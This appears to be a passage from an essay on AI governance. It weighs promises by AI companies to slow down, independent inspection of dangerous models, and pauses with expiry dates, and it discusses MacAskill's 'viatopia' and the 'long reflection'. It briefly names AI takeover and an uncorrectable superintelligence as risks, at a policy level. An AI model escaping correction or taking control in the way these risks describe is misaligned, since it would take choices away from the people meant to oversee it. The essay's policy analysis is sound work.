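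The open-ended view makes it too easy to excuse doing nothing. If every solution brings new problems, a company can always say that the next model will have faults too, so it may as well release this one. The view also has no rule for when to stop. Postrel's five features describe how to make good rules, but not how much danger is too much.

A company that promises to slow down without saying what would make it stop has the weaknesses of both views. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Amodei says the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't check what a company believes. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's promise not to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until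 it can be done safely". That promise also depends on who decides what counts as safe.

Even a published standard may be too low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". A promise to follow those practices more consistently would not satisfy someone who agreed with him.

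### A limited condition and an open future

The open-ended view is the better guide when users bear most of the risk and people can undo the harm, while the problem view is better when a single mistake could be impossible to recover from. Decision-makers can use both by defining success only for the next dangerous step and leaving later choices to later people.

Developers could then release most models in stages and fix problems as they arose. They would hold back any model that might cause irrecoverable harm, and keep its weights private, until an independent body agreed that it met a standard written in advance. Several companies could keep competing under an inspector that built no AI. Governments would fund alignment research and defences that would help if alignment failed. Every pause would expire on a set date unless a legislature renewed it, and would include a condition for ending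 it sooner.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls a suitable destination "viatopia". It is a state from which people could find their way to a very good future even if they haven't yet agreed on what that future should be, unlike a utopia, which is a finished design for a good society. People would need, for example, to be reasonably safe from catastrophe and able to argue freely and change their minds. Reaching viatopia therefore requires more than avoiding a loss of control to AIs, because a dictator with obedient AIs could prevent an AI takeover and still leave everyone else with no choices.

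MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have also discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe, would spend perhaps centuries working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a vast scale. People might, for example, delay settling other star systems until they have thought harder about what kinds of minds should live there.

Dynamists can object that waiting would require the control they fear. If most people wanted to wait but one group launched its ships, someone would have to stop that group to keep the wait going. Someone would also have to decide which actions were irreversible and watch for secret attempts to carry them out. A government able to do all this for centuries could lock in its own values while claiming to keep the question open. The thinking might also go badly, since people might never agree, or AI advisers might steer them all towards the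 same answer.

The objection applies strongly to a worldwide halt to major decisions, but less to viatopia, which doesn't require everyone to stop and think at once. Families, religions and countries could keep trying different ways of life, and people might learn more about what is valuable from those experiments than from a long debate. Control could be limited to the few actions that would take everyone else's choices away, such as building a superintelligence that nobody could correct.

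Even such narrow control is risky, because a limit that lapses every few years might run out just when the danger is greatest, while a permanent one could outlast any reason for it. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and dividing oversight among several independent bodies. This approach is the better bet as long as legislatures can still judge the danger for themselves, because they can renew a short limit but might never be able to remove a permanent one.
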